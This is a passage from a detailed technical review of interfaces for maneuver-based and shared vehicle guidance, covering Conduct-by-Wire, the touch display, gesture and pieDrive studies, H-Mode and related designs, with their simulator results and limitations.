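The maximum speed on a curve depends on how much lateral (sideways) acceleration people find comfortable. A car at speed *v* on a curve of radius *R* has a lateral acceleration of *v*²/*R*, so the highest comfortable speed is √(*aR*), where *a* is the greatest lateral acceleration the driver should feel. Geyer uses limits of 3 to 4 m/s², based on a 1993 study by Fuchs of how people drive on real roads. For a 100-meter radius, that gives a maximum speed of 62 to 72 km/h.

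Next, the car reads traffic signs, lights, stop lines and the arrows on the road. It discards any path it is not allowed to use, such as the wrong way down a one-way street, and adds speed limits, priority rules and stopping points to the remaining paths. It also uses the arrows and the positions of the paths to determine which maneuver each path belongs to. For example, a path into a side road on the left becomes "turn left", a command the car can offer to the driver.

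The car accounts for other road users last. It assigns each one either to a path or to surroundings that it can ignore, and predicts their movement from their current and past speed and direction. The car adds a stopping point to its own path if someone with priority is about to cross, and adds the necessary braking if a slower vehicle is ahead.

At this point, several requirements on the car's speed may conflict. For example, reaching the driver's desired speed may require acceleration while a slower vehicle ahead requires braking. The longitudinal controller always applies the lowest of the required accelerations, so in this case the car brakes. The lateral controller calculates the steering angle from the shape of the path.

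In principle, this is enough for Franz's car to handle roundabouts, slip roads, junctions where traffic from the right has priority, and lane changes in traffic, provided the automation can fully carry out the driver's commands. Building such a car was still a research problem, so Franz tested the controls only in a driving simulator, where the software already has the position of every lane and vehicle.

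Geyer points out that earlier work on Conduct-by-Wire relied entirely on the automation to decide whether a maneuver was safe, without considering technical limits. Geyer's thesis therefore compared the information the car would need at junctions with what radar, lidar, cameras, ultrasound and digital maps could provide in 2013. These sensors could meet the basic requirements but had limits in providing context knowledge, which Geyer treats separately from knowledge of the road layout.

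### A lane change to the left

*How to conduct a car?* (Kauer, Schreiber and Bruder, 2010) uses flowcharts to design the interaction between driver and car, including how the car should behave and what it should display. Its example is a lane change to the right. A change to the left poses the same problems, for instance when a driver on a motorway wants to travel at 120 km/h but is following a lorry at 80.

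1. Before any command, the car is following the road. It has detected the left lane and checks the marking in between, over a distance that depends on its speed. If the line is solid, a lane change is not possible. The display shows the driver which maneuvers are available.
2. The driver commands "change lane left". The maneuver control selects the driving functions for it.
3. The car checks whether it can follow the new trajectory, given the vehicles in the left lane and their predicted movements.
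4. If the lane is clear, the new trajectory replaces the old one and the car moves over. If not, the car stays behind the lorry, and keeps updating the trajectory and checking it for ten seconds. In that time it covers about 220 meters.
5. If a gap appears within the ten seconds, the car changes lane without asking the driver again. Otherwise it drops the command and continues to follow its lane. A driver who still wants to overtake has to repeat the command.
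6. Once in the left lane, the car returns to following the road and, if nothing is in the way, speeds up to 120 km/h. At a comfortable 1 to 2 m/s², this takes roughly 6 to 11 seconds. The car then stays in the left lane until it receives another command.

The ten-second limit comes from Schreiber, who assumed that drivers can usually keep track of the situation for that long and still remember what they commanded. That is plausible, and any fixed limit is a compromise. Drivers in dense traffic would have to keep repeating commands if the limit were much shorter, while a longer one might let the car change lanes after the driver had forgotten the command.

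Traffic can change substantially in as little as ten seconds. A car approaching from behind at 50 km/h above the automated vehicle's speed gains 125 meters in nine seconds. By then, the driver's mirror check from before the command is out of date, and the safety of the lane change depends on the automated vehicle's own check.

Geyer writes that drivers can alter the task through the command interface at any time, so they can replace the lane change with a new command. They can also cancel it by braking or steering, but this switches off the whole system, not just the maneuver. That is fine while the car is still waiting behind the lorry, but less comfortable when the car is halfway across the line, because a driver who brakes to cancel the lane change must immediately steer as well.

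### How drivers divide up a route

The developers wanted the commands to match how drivers already think about driving, so that people could use them with little learning. Schreiber and colleagues first presented a catalog in 2009 and tested it the following year.

Their main method was what they called a decision-point analysis. According to Franz, participants watched videos of traffic situations, filmed from the driver's point of view, and had to identify and name the decisions the driver made. Schreiber, Kauer and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of a maneuver catalog for a maneuver-based vehicle guidance system*, combined this with eye tracking and with thinking aloud, in which people say what they are thinking as they carry out a task. The study took place partly in the field and partly in the laboratory. The aim was to find out how a driver would divide a particular route into maneuvers,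 starting from the existing catalog.

After a maneuver they had named, such as turning left, the participants expected the car to follow the road, brake and move off again without a command. The implicit maneuver is based on this expectation. The analysis also produced the three parameters.

This is reasonable evidence that the commands make sense to people, but weaker evidence that the catalog is the right one. The 2010 study started with a catalog and tested how well it fitted, so a quite different division was less likely to emerge. Videos also favor visible decisions. If a driver considers overtaking and decides against it, nothing happens on the screen, although in a real car this would also be a guidance-level decision. Franz lists the maneuvers but does not say how many participants named each one, so it is hard to tell how far they agreed.

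A later experiment casts some doubt on the fit. To study cars that normally drive themselves but let the passenger intervene, Detjen and colleagues put 20 people in a parked Tesla and showed them a video of an automated drive on a large screen. Whenever a maneuver began, a symbol for it appeared for ten seconds, and the participants gave whatever spoken command seemed right to them. In a separate run, they used gestures.

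The researchers gave each maneuver an agreement score, where 1 means everyone gave the same command. For spoken commands, turning left and turning right both scored 0.81, but changing lanes scored only 0.22 to the right and 0.17 to the left. Some people named the lane, some the movement, and some the purpose, such as "overtake". Drivers seem to have a settled name for turning but not for changing lanes, even though that is the standard example of a maneuver command.

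Participants also merged maneuvers that the catalog separates. Many said "left" or "right" for both turning and changing lanes. They also used similar gestures for those two maneuvers, for starting and going straight, and for stopping and parking. Detjen and colleagues concluded that the catalog does not match how people think about maneuvers, and suggested that the five commands straight, stop, left, right and park might be enough. The car would infer from context whether "right" meant a turn or a lane change.

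This result is limited because the symbols had already divided the drive into Schreiber's nine maneuvers. The experiment tested what people call those maneuvers, not whether they would have divided the drive that way. Using one word for two maneuvers also doesn't prove that people confuse them. A passenger giving directions might say "right" for both a turn and a lane change and know which one the driver should make. Still, a shorter set of commands would be easier to learn, and on most roads the context would show which maneuver the driver means, except where both are possible at once. On a road with two right-turn lanes, a driver in the left one might say "right" to make the turn or to move into the other lane first.

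### Situations that fit the catalog badly

Overtaking is missing from both versions of the catalog. Detjen and colleagues note that the driver can overtake by commanding a lane change to the left, a new desired speed and a lane change to the right. This works well on a motorway, where a driver who forgets the last command stays in the left lane longer than necessary. On a rural road with one lane in each direction, the left lane carries oncoming traffic, so forgetting the last command could be fatal unless the automation returns the car to its own lane without a command.

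A delivery van parked half in the lane is a more ordinary problem. Shifting the car by 20 percent of the lane width rarely gets it past the van. A full lane change moves the car further than necessary and needs a second command to undo. A human driver would swing out a little and come back, but the catalog doesn't include that maneuver.

Junctions with more than four arms are also awkward. "Left", "right" and "straight ahead" can distinguish three ways out, which is enough for an ordinary crossroads. A junction of five roads has four ways out, so the driver needs another way to indicate the intended one. Neither version has a command for reversing or making a U-turn.

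The developers allowed for places where maneuver commands stop working. Geyer describes how the automation can reduce the range of commands in surroundings with little structure, where it may not find clear lanes to plan with. The driver then has to do some of the work that maneuver commands were supposed to remove. The driver can also reduce the range deliberately, for example to adjust the path more directly.

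## Interfaces for giving maneuver commands

The steering wheel and pedals are poorly suited to giving maneuver commands. As Franz points out, they suit quantities that change continuously, such as how tightly the car turns. A maneuver command is discrete, since the driver either asks for a lane change or doesn't. A steering movement can also be ambiguous, because different maneuvers can go in the same direction. If a driver on a street with two lanes nudges the wheel to the right shortly before a junction, the driver could be asking to move into the right-hand lane or to turn onto the road on the right.

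The problem with push buttons is that the available maneuvers change as the car drives. A button on the left would either change its meaning from place to place or do nothing for much of the trip. Franz expected either design to make the system harder to learn and to cause mistakes, although PRORETA 3 later managed with the ordinary indicator stalk. The Conduct-by-Wire researchers built new devices instead, and Franz compared them in three rounds of simulator studies.

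### Why gaze and input errors

Franz took his criteria from standards and guidelines for conventional cars, but many of them were useless for automated driving. Researchers often judge how distracting a device is by how far the car drifts in its lane or how often the driver corrects the steering, but these measure the automation's performance when the automation is steering. Franz also ruled out measures of workload and anything that required a secondary task. He was left with three measures: where drivers looked, how often their commands failed, and what they thought of the device.

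Franz put the driver's gaze first because the driver still has to monitor the car and take over if it fails. He wanted drivers to distribute their glances as they do in manual driving, and to look at the input device no more often. Each glance at the device was to last at most 1.5 seconds, a limit he took from the guidelines.

Franz distinguished two kinds of input error. In a false negative, the driver gives a command and the system recognizes nothing. In a false positive, the system recognizes a different command from the one the driver gave. He allowed no false positives, and false negatives in at most 2 percent of inputs. The 2 percent limit comes from a guideline that speech recognizers in cars should get at least 98 percent of inputs right. Franz considered it strict enough because the simulated car avoided collisions by itself, so a missed command would only inconvenience the driver.

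These measures are sensible for choosing between devices, but they are weak evidence of situation awareness. Someone can look at the road without noticing much, and Franz did not test what his participants had noticed.

### The touch display

The first device was an 8.4-inch touchscreen in the middle of the steering wheel. It stayed upright when the wheel turned, and its surface could vibrate to confirm a touch. Nine symbols stood for the maneuvers. Unavailable ones were gray, and the active one had a blue frame. Below the symbols, the driver could set the desired speed by moving a red triangle along a scale. Other buttons changed the time gap and the position in the lane. A small head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, repeated the active maneuver and the speed.

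The car was meant to tell the driver if it could not carry out a command and, where appropriate, make a counterproposal, as Bruder and Winner (2011) describe in *Zukunft der Fahrzeugführung kooperativ oder autonom?*, the proceedings of a Darmstadt colloquium. The driver could accept the counterproposal by touching its symbol, or ask for something else.

Michael Schreiber tested the display with 41 people, who drove 120 km of simulated motorway once with maneuver commands and once by hand. They made about 14 percent fewer lane changes with commands (2,636) than by hand (3,068). The time they spent looking at the road, the interior mirror and the traffic signs did not differ significantly between the two drives, but they looked at the input device much more when using commands. This is to be expected, because drivers cannot find the controls on a flat screen by touch. One of the guidelines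 Franz consulted advises against any touchscreens in cars.

### Drawing the maneuver

Franz's alternative separated the control from the display. It moved all the information to the head-up display, and the driver gave commands on a touchpad in the right armrest without needing to look at it.

To command a maneuver, the driver drew its path with one finger: an S-shaped stroke for a lane change, an arc like a quarter turn for a turn, and a straight line for going straight ahead. The different shapes distinguished a lane change to the right from a right turn. Two-finger gestures adjusted the time gap or the position in the lane, and four-finger gestures adjusted the desired speed. Drivers could gesture anywhere on the pad and at any speed. They didn't have to memorize the strokes, because the maneuver symbols in the head-up display showed them.

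In the first study, 29 people drove 18 km of simulated motorway with each of three interfaces: the touch display, the gestures, and an ordinary wheel and pedals. They practiced for 4 km before each drive. Franz could analyze eye-tracking data from 15 of them.

The gestures largely solved the problem of drivers looking at the interface. Drivers looked at the touch display an average of 37.5 times per drive, but at the gesture pad only 3.5 times. Every driver looked at the touch display for longer than 1.5 seconds at least once, and the longest glance lasted 14 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 470 meters.

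However, the gesture system recognized only 73 percent of the gestures, while the touch display recognized every command. The gesture system also once mistook a lane change to the right for one to the left. Drivers found commands easier to give on the touch display, although they considered it more distracting. Fourteen drivers preferred the touch display and 15 preferred the gestures.

Franz mostly blamed the hardware. His team had built the pad themselves, and its optical sensor often lost track of a finger that wasn't pressing hard enough. Drivers tended to look down after a failed gesture, presumably to check where their hand was, so he expected better recognition to also reduce these glances.

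The study also found a problem with the displays, unrelated to the input device. When another vehicle blocked a lane change, the car waited up to ten seconds for a gap, as designed, but the displays did not show that it was waiting. Several drivers misunderstood which maneuver was active. The exchange of proposals that the designers intended depends on the driver knowing the status of a command.

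### pieDrive

For the second round, Franz replaced the homemade pad with an iPad showing a black screen and redesigned the head-up display. The display now drew the car's future path on the road as an arrow as wide as the car. The tip marked where the car would stop if the driver set the desired speed to zero, assuming gentle braking at 2 m/s². At 120 km/h, that point is about 280 meters ahead. Behind another vehicle, a crossbar replaced the tip and showed the driver that the car had detected the vehicle. If traffic blocked a lane change, a red line appeared along the lane marking and began to blink after seven of the ten seconds.

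He also added a third interface, pieDrive, named after the pie menus used in computer software. The head-up display shows a semicircle with one segment for each available maneuver, arranged by direction, so that "turn right" lies further to the right than "change lane right". To give a command, the driver

1. puts a finger anywhere on the pad, which makes that point the center of an invisible copy of the menu;
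2. slides the finger towards the desired maneuver, whereupon its segment lights up and a dashed line on the road previews the path;
3. lifts the finger to confirm, or returns it to the center and lifts it there to cancel.

The software only has to determine which segment the finger is in, not interpret the shape of a stroke. Drivers still set the parameters with two or four fingers, as in the gesture interface.

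Fifty people tested all three interfaces on the same 18 km of motorway, this time without a manual drive for comparison. Franz had usable eye-tracking data for 22 of them. The table combines the two rounds and shows glances as averages per drive.

| Study and interface | Gaze on road or head-up display | Gaze on input device | Glances at input device | Longest such glance | Inputs recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
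| First, wheel and pedals | 97.3% | 0.07% | 0.5 | 2.0 s | – |
| First, touch display | 89.9% | 7.4% | 37.5 | 14 s | 100% |
| First, gestures | 96.3% | 0.3% | 3.5 | 2.0 s | 73% |
| Second, touch display | 83.4% | 10.5% | 60.8 | 26 s | 100% |
| Second, gestures | 93.8% | 0.8% | 4.5 | 8 s | 74.6% |
| Second, pieDrive | 93.8% | 0.5% | 3.5 | 3 s | 78.1% |

Participants liked pieDrive best, giving it 7.6 out of 10, against 6.1 for the touch display and 5.9 for the gestures. They found maneuvers as easy to command with it as with the touch display, and easier than with gestures. They also considered it as robust against errors as the touch display, although more than a fifth of their inputs had failed.

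A much better touchpad raised the gesture recognition rate only from 73 to 74.6 percent, which casts doubt on Franz's earlier diagnosis. Either the old touchpad wasn't the main problem, or new faults had replaced the old ones. For pieDrive, he found that some drivers moved their finger sideways along the lower edge of the semicircle, where the contact point switched back and forth between the maneuver and the cancel area.

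The advantage in gaze also needs a closer look. In the table, a glance at the menu in the head-up display counts the same as a glance at the road. Franz had some reason for this, because the new display drew the path on the road and the eye tracker could not separate the two. But he could separate out glances at the menu and the parameters, which took up 17.5 percent of the time with pieDrive and 11.4 percent with the touch display. Without them, drivers looked at the road 76.3 percent of the time with pieDrive and 72.1 percent with the touch display, and this difference was not statistically significant. (For the gestures, at 77.4 percent, it was.)

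So pieDrive mainly moved drivers' glances from the steering wheel to the windshield. This still helps, since a driver reading a head-up display can notice a brake light more easily than one looking down at the wheel. But the benefit is smaller than if drivers had spent more time watching traffic, and the 93.8 percent figure overstates it.

Pairing the touch display with a better head-up display did not seem to help. Franz had hoped that drivers would look down only to touch a symbol, but they looked down more often than in the first study. However, the participants were different, and he did not test the change statistically.

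### Into town

Drivers need only a few commands on the motorway. In town, they may need several turns in quick succession, at junctions that the basic catalog doesn't cover. Franz cites a junction in Gründau-Lieblos, east of Frankfurt, where a driver can take any of four exits from a single lane, and proposes adding commands such as "half left" and "half right".

This creates a new difficulty because the driver and the car must classify each road the same way. A driver might, for example, see a road as "straight ahead" when the car classifies it as "half right". Franz solved this by showing the result before the driver confirms the command, which pieDrive already did with its dashed line. He dropped the other two interfaces at this point because more symbols would have required smaller buttons or submenus on the touch display, and the gesture software, which already missed a quarter of the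 inputs, would have had to distinguish a turn from a half turn.

Drivers also had less time to enter a maneuver. Franz assumed that the car could sense 100 meters ahead in town and needed up to 60 meters of that range to cover the whole junction. At 50 km/h, the remaining 40 meters give the driver 2.9 seconds.

Before the third study, Franz rewrote the pieDrive software and extended the menu below the semicircle, so that a sideways movement landed safely in a segment. He let the segments grow when there were fewer options. Segments of fixed size would have been easier to learn because they would always be in the same place, but they would have had to be small enough to leave room for every possible maneuver. The variable sizes seem to have worked, as drivers strayed into a wrong segment only about once in every five or six commands and could correct this before lifting their finger.

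Twenty people took part on four days, each a week apart. They compared pieDrive with a wheel and pedals on a route through a town, along country roads, down a motorway and into a second town, following signs to their destination. Most drives took about half an hour, but each participant also drove once with each interface for about an hour and a half. For this study, the simulator had a real car body and a 210-degree view to the front.

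The short route had 9 decision points and the long route had 14. Without a command, the car would have taken the wrong road or stopped at each of them, so the driver had to act. Franz analyzed the first, the last and the long drive with each interface, a total of 640 passes through a decision point per interface.

The software recognized every input, but drivers made errors at 55 decision points with pieDrive and at five with the wheel and pedals, or roughly 9 percent against 1 percent. At 47 of the 55, they gave no command. Most of the errors happened on the first drive, when participants averaged two errors across the nine decision points. By the last drive, the average had fallen to 0.2, which was not significantly different from manual driving.

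Franz attributes the early mistakes to the lack of a practice drive. Participants had only read a description of the system and apparently did not understand which way the car would go by default. This explanation is probably right, but the mistakes also reveal a weakness of the default rules. A driver who doesn't know that the car follows a bending priority road has no reason to command "straight ahead". A manual driver can't make this mistake, because following the bend requires turning the wheel.

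The participants also knew the route by the last drive, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from learning to use pieDrive rather than learning where to turn.

Drivers sometimes repeated a command that the car had already accepted, on average 2.8 times over the three drives. Franz took this as a sign that they hadn't realized the right maneuver was under way, even though the display had become much more informative since the first round.

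Entering a maneuver took 1.05 seconds on the first drive and 0.78 seconds on the last, well within the limit of 2.9 seconds. But Franz measured only the time between putting the finger down and lifting it. The driver also has to see which maneuvers are available, choose one and find the pad, and the measurements don't show whether drivers can do all of this within 2.9 seconds.

### Where drivers looked after four weeks

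Franz had usable eye-tracking data for 14 of the 20 participants. On the first drive, they looked at the road or the head-up display 93.4 percent of the time with pieDrive and 95.2 percent with the wheel and pedals, which was not a significant difference. They looked in the mirrors about twice as much with pieDrive (2 percent of the time against 0.9), which is desirable when the driver is supervising the car instead of steering it.

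By the last drive, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road and head-up display had fallen to 88.4 percent with pieDrive, compared with 96.2 percent in manual driving. With pieDrive, they spent 9.1 percent of the time looking at other things around them, compared with 2.4 percent in manual driving. Participants differed widely, and Franz says only some of them accounted for the shift. He suggests that these participants may have been partly withdrawing from the driving task, but doesn't think his data are enough to tell.

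This is the most important result of the three rounds, and only the third study could have produced it. If Franz had stopped after the first day, pieDrive would have met his requirement for gaze. He cites studies of adaptive cruise control suggesting that drivers need at least two weeks of regular use before their behavior settles, but his participants had used pieDrive for a total of only about three hours.

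The studies have other limits. Most participants were in their twenties, and all the driving took place in a fixed-base simulator. Its head-up display always drew the path in the right place, which is much harder in a real car. Vibration in a real car could also lift a driver's finger off the pad, and lifting the finger confirms a command in pieDrive. Franz did not study safety, workload or the change between maneuver commands and manual driving. The last omission matters most, because he judged the interfaces by gaze on the grounds that drivers should be ready to take over, but he did not test them taking over.

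### Gestures on the steering wheel

In the Vorreiter project, a group led by RWTH Aachen University returned to the steering wheel as the input device. The idea came from horse riding, where the rider guides the horse continuously with the reins but can also start a whole sequence of movements with a single signal. In *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures*, Herzberger, Usai and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of signal: pushing or twisting the wheel in the direction of the maneuver, and swiping a finger along the rim, where the supplier Valeo had installed touch sensors and lights.

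The gestures indicate only a direction (forward, back, left or right), and the car works out from the situation which maneuver the driver means. This assumes that the ambiguity Franz worried about seldom matters in practice. On a motorway with no exit nearby, for example, "right" can only mean a lane change. Cancelling is easier than in Conduct-by-Wire, because a gesture in the opposite direction stops the maneuver and leaves the automation on.

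Twenty-six people aged 19 to 64 spent about four hours each in a static simulator. They drove by hand and with both kinds of gesture, once under partial automation and once at SAE Levels 3 and 4. The route included country roads with T-junctions, a motorway with roadworks and a parking lot. Participants first tried each system without an explanation, so that the researchers could see how much of it was self-evident.

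Most gestures had the right result, which could include the car recognizing a command and correctly refusing it as unsafe. In every condition, drivers resolved more than 75 percent of the situations as intended, counting repeated attempts. That rate is encouraging for a first encounter with an unfamiliar control, but it would be far too low on the road, where drivers could miss as many as one turn in four.

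Most of the problems occurred in partial automation, where drivers had to keep at least one hand on the wheel. The sensors sometimes registered a resting hand as part of a two-handed swipe, and forward and backward swipes produced a fairly high rate of false positives. Pushing and twisting had a different problem. If the driver twisted too gently, the car did not register a command, but the wheel was still connected to the steering, so the car slowly drifted into the next lane under manual control. This could not happen in the more automated mode, where the wheel did not steer the car directly.

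Participants preferred pushing and twisting the steering wheel to swiping at both levels of automation, and at Levels 3 and 4 they also preferred it to driving by hand. The wheel therefore works reasonably well for giving commands once it no longer has to steer. It suits maneuver-based driving less well, because a driver who may have to take over at any moment needs a wheel that steers.

### Queues

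With all these devices, the driver gives one command at a time and the car carries it out as soon as it can. An alternative interface lets the driver drag several maneuvers into a queue, which the car carries out in order.

A queue would ease the time pressure that Franz calculated for towns. A driver who knows the way could enter the next three turns while waiting at a red light, instead of entering each one in the last 40 meters before the junction. The queue would also show the driver at a glance what the car will do next, which might have prevented some of the 47 missing commands in the third study.

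Queuing commands suits some maneuvers better than others. The road layout does not change while a command waits, so a queued turn stays valid. A lane change depends on traffic that nobody can foresee a minute ahead, and the driver may no longer have a reason to change lanes when the car reaches that command. Queued turns also depend on their order. If the car has to drop one because the road is closed, the next "turn right" in the queue would apply to the wrong street.

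The larger objection is that a queue weakens the argument that giving commands keeps the driver attentive. Someone who enters five maneuvers in advance checks the traffic at most once. A long enough queue is a route, so the driver has moved up from Donges's guidance level to his navigation level.

### Speech and gestures in the air

Franz rejected speech input because drivers want to be able to talk to their passengers and because speech recognizers of the time struggled with background noise and other voices. Speech should still do well on his main criterion, since it keeps the driver's eyes on the road and hands free.

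The second reason is much weaker than it was in 2014, because speech recognition has improved greatly. Language models also remove the need for a fixed vocabulary, which helps because people use different terms for a lane change, as Detjen and colleagues found. A language model can map "get over", "go left" and "overtake him" to the same command without the driver having to learn any of them.

Better speech recognition doesn't resolve ambiguity in the request itself, such as a "right" that could mean a turn or a lane change. The system could ask which one the driver means, but a question and an answer would use up most of the 2.9 seconds that Franz allows in town. Showing the interpretation as a dashed path on the road, as pieDrive does, would be quicker if the driver could accept or reject it just as quickly. Just saying "take the next right" takes longer than the 0.78 seconds that practiced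 drivers needed with pieDrive.

Unsafe requests are less of a problem if the language model only selects a maneuver, because the car then checks that maneuver against the traffic, as it does after a touchscreen input. A misheard "left" leads at worst to an unwanted change into a free lane. The car loses this protection if the model can set the path or speed directly.

Mid-air gestures are also appealing because they are hands-free, but they face more obstacles. A camera would have to distinguish a turn from a lane change, and participants in a study by Detjen and colleagues made similar movements for both. Franz's software missed a quarter of the strokes that drivers made on a touchpad, even though the correct shape was displayed in front of them.

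## Continuous sharing of guidance through the steering control

In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver acts only when there is a decision to make. In H-Mode, the main alternative, the driver and the automation guide the car together through a control device that the driver holds and both can move. Frank Flemisch and others at NASA outlined the idea in 2003, and researchers at the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Munich developed it for cars.

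The H stands for "horse". A rider feels through the reins where the horse is going and can use them to turn it, but doesn't decide where it puts its feet. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) compares this image to the desktop metaphor in computing. The image is meant to give drivers a simple, non-technical picture of a complicated system.

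### Tight and loose reins

The control device can be a steering wheel with an accelerator pedal, or a sidestick, which is a joystick that replaces both. Motors let the automation push against the driver's hand or make the device vibrate. *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, describes a version with three modes.

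| Mode | Driver's grip | Who chooses the maneuver | Who steers and controls speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight Rein | Firm | Driver | Mostly the driver, with light forces from the automation |
| Loose Rein | Light | Driver, by moving the device | Mostly the automation |
| Secured Rein | Hands off | Automation | Automation |

In Loose Rein, the driver steers, accelerates or brakes as if driving by hand, and the software identifies the maneuver that best fits the movement. For example, it interprets a push to the left as a command to change to the left lane. The head-up display then draws the new path on the road, so the driver can react if the software has misinterpreted the movement. The driver uses the same kinds of movement to adjust the speed, the time gap and the position within the lane, so a push to the left can also mean that the driver only wants to keep further left in the same lane.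 Much the same ambiguity led Franz to reject the steering wheel for Conduct-by-Wire.

Sensors in the device measure how firmly the driver grips it. Once the driver has enabled the function with a button, tightening the grip changes Loose Rein to Tight Rein, and relaxing it changes the mode back. The grip needed to enter a mode differs from the grip needed to leave it, so small variations in pressure don't switch the mode back and forth. As the change to Loose Rein proceeds, the device vibrates faster and arrows on a display point to the new mode.

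Baltzer and colleagues consider grip an intuitive signal because people use more force when they want more influence. That seems right for a driver who has decided to take over, but people also grip harder when startled, and a startled driver may not be ready to steer.

### Serial or parallel, simultaneous or sequential

Pfromm sorts these designs by two distinctions that Hakuli, Flemisch and others drew in 2012. In a serial arrangement, the driver can influence the car only through the automation, whereas in a parallel one, both can act on the car directly. The driver and the automation act simultaneously if both contribute at once, or if the automation carries out the driver's continuous inputs without delay. They act sequentially if they take turns, or if the driver's inputs are separate events such as commands.

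| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | H-Mode | Conduct-by-Wire |
| Parallel | Lane-keeping assistance that adds force to an ordinary steering wheel | PRORETA 3 |

Pfromm classifies the three research projects, while the classification of the lane-keeping example follows from the definitions. PRORETA 3 counts as parallel because its driver can still act on the car directly.

The table lists H-Mode as serial because software between the control device and the wheels determines how much the driver's movement affects them. This classification is less obvious because the driver and the automation both push on the same device, which makes the arrangement look parallel.

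Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, describe a simpler serial design in which the driver feels no force from the automation at all. The software calculates the final steering input as

*u* = *wd* + (1 − *w*)*a*,

where *d* is the driver's steering angle, *a* is the automation's and *w* is the driver's share of authority. If the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees, the automation's angle is 2 degrees and *w* is 0.25, the car responds as if the wheel had turned 4 degrees. The software raises or lowers *w* according to what it infers about the driver's intention. Li and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with a mathematical model that assumes the driver has learned how the blending works. A real driver who hadn't learned it would find the car responding differently to the same movement and would feel nothing in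 the wheel to explain why.

### How H-Mode settles disagreements

Blending works badly when the driver and the automation have chosen different maneuvers. If the driver wants to go left at a fork and the automation is heading right, averaging their steering inputs sends the car straight into whatever stands in the middle. Baltzer and colleagues therefore added an "interaction mediator", a set of software modules that arbitrate between the driver and the automation by negotiating a single decision in time to act on it.

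One module arbitrates mode changes. The driver normally chooses the mode, and the automation requests a change only to return control when it can no longer handle the situation. The module also checks that someone is there to take control. If a driver in Secured Rein presses the button for Tight Rein without touching the stick, the car issues a warning and delays the change.

Another module arbitrates the maneuver. It lists the possible maneuvers, rates the advantages and disadvantages of each and suggests the one with the best score. In Secured Rein the automation generally carries out its own suggestion, while in Loose Rein it follows the driver's choice. A third module adapts the trajectory, for instance when a Loose Rein driver wants more distance from a lorry in the next lane.

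A "coupling valve" combines the driver's and the automation's inputs into one command for the car. The automation might contribute 30 percent of the necessary steering angle in Tight Rein and about 70 percent in Loose Rein.

In an emergency, the automation can override the driver. If a driver in Tight Rein is closing fast on an obstacle and does nothing, the device first ticks, then vibrates and pushes back with growing force. If that fails, the software disconnects the driver's input and brakes or swerves by itself.

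Drivers learn to ignore warnings that come too early, so timing these stages takes judgment. Heesen, Kelsch and colleagues (2010), in *Haptisch-multimodale Interaktion für hochautomatisierte, kooperative Fahrzeugführung bei Fahrstreifenwechsel-, Brems- und Ausweichmanövern*, based the timing on the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. For a car travelling at 120 km/h, 50 meters behind a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, this is 4.5 seconds. The lowest stage begins around when drivers typically decide to change lanes. The limits of the next stages depend on how quickly distracted and attentive drivers react, and in the last stage the automation acts at once.

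Heesen and colleagues also asked six people how they expected a horse-like car to behave when it closes on a slower vehicle. The participants played the part of the automation in a simulator, moving the wheel and pedals as they thought it should. A researcher held a second set of controls, coupled to the first, and felt their movements through it.

For Tight Rein, nobody expected the car to intervene while there was still plenty of time. For Loose Rein, five of the six expected it to change lanes by itself at this early stage or soon after. This expectation conflicts with the later version of H-Mode, in which the Loose Rein driver must choose the lane change. Six people are too few to establish how common the expectation is, but the metaphor makes it a natural one, since a horse will walk around an obstacle without waiting for the rider. A driver who makes this mistake may stay behind the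 lorry, waiting for the car to overtake.

### Who is leading?

A touchscreen command makes it easy to tell afterwards who decided on a lane change, but when the driver and the system both apply force to the steering wheel, this has to be inferred from the forces. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, describes a method that multiplies each side's steering torque by the car's sideways speed and averages the result over a short period. A clearly positive value for the driver means that the driver is steering in the direction the car is moving, and so has the initiative. If the system's value is also positive, the two agree, and if it is negative, the driver is overriding the system.

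The method works less well when the system has the initiative, because it is then hard to tell whether the driver is going along or resisting. Designers would particularly want to detect a driver who is resisting unsuccessfully, because that driver may have seen something the sensors missed.

### A design based on partner dancing

In *Follow My Lead*, Weiss and Gerdes (2023) describe a driver assistance system that shares decisions as well as control. They took the idea from partner dancing, in which the leader chooses each move from a small repertoire that both dancers know and signals it to the follower through touch and motion. In the car, the driver always leads, which is meant to prevent confusion about who decides.

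The system works in three steps, which it repeats continuously:

1. It plans a trajectory for every available maneuver. On a road with oncoming traffic, the repertoire is keeping the lane, following the vehicle ahead and passing it.
2. It compares each plan with what the driver is doing with the wheel and pedals, and selects the plan that fits best. A penalty for rapid changes keeps it from flickering between maneuvers. The indicator makes a maneuver to that side progressively easier to select.
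3. It helps the driver carry out the selected plan.

The system assists steering with a torque proportional to the difference between the planned angle and the driver's. The torque becomes stiffer as the car gets closer to a collision or the edge of the road. For speed, the software includes the driver's pedal input in its calculations and sends the result to the engine and brakes, and the driver feels no corresponding force in the pedals. In Pfromm's terms, the steering is parallel, the speed control is serial, and both are simultaneous.

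Weiss and Gerdes tested the system in a real car on a test track in California, with virtual traffic that only the driver could see. In one test, the driver came up behind a vehicle doing about 23 km/h while another approached in the opposite lane at 29 km/h. The driver first tried to pass without indicating, and had to accelerate and steer left a couple of times against resistance from the wheel before the system recognized the attempt. The driver then dropped back, indicated and tried again, and this time smaller movements were enough. During the pass, the system steered away from the oncoming vehicle, slowed down to leave more room and then accelerated to complete the maneuver.

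These tests show that the system works, but not how drivers cope with it. Weiss and Gerdes credit Conduct-by-Wire and similar systems with making the driver's decision unambiguous, but criticize them because the driver gives only occasional input and so drops out of the control loop. Yet their own system worked much better when the driver used the indicator, which is a discrete command. They point out that the driver still communicates mainly through the wheel and pedals, but the design is best regarded as a hybrid, in which a discrete signal announces the maneuver and continuous contact guides it.

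### Experiments with H-Mode

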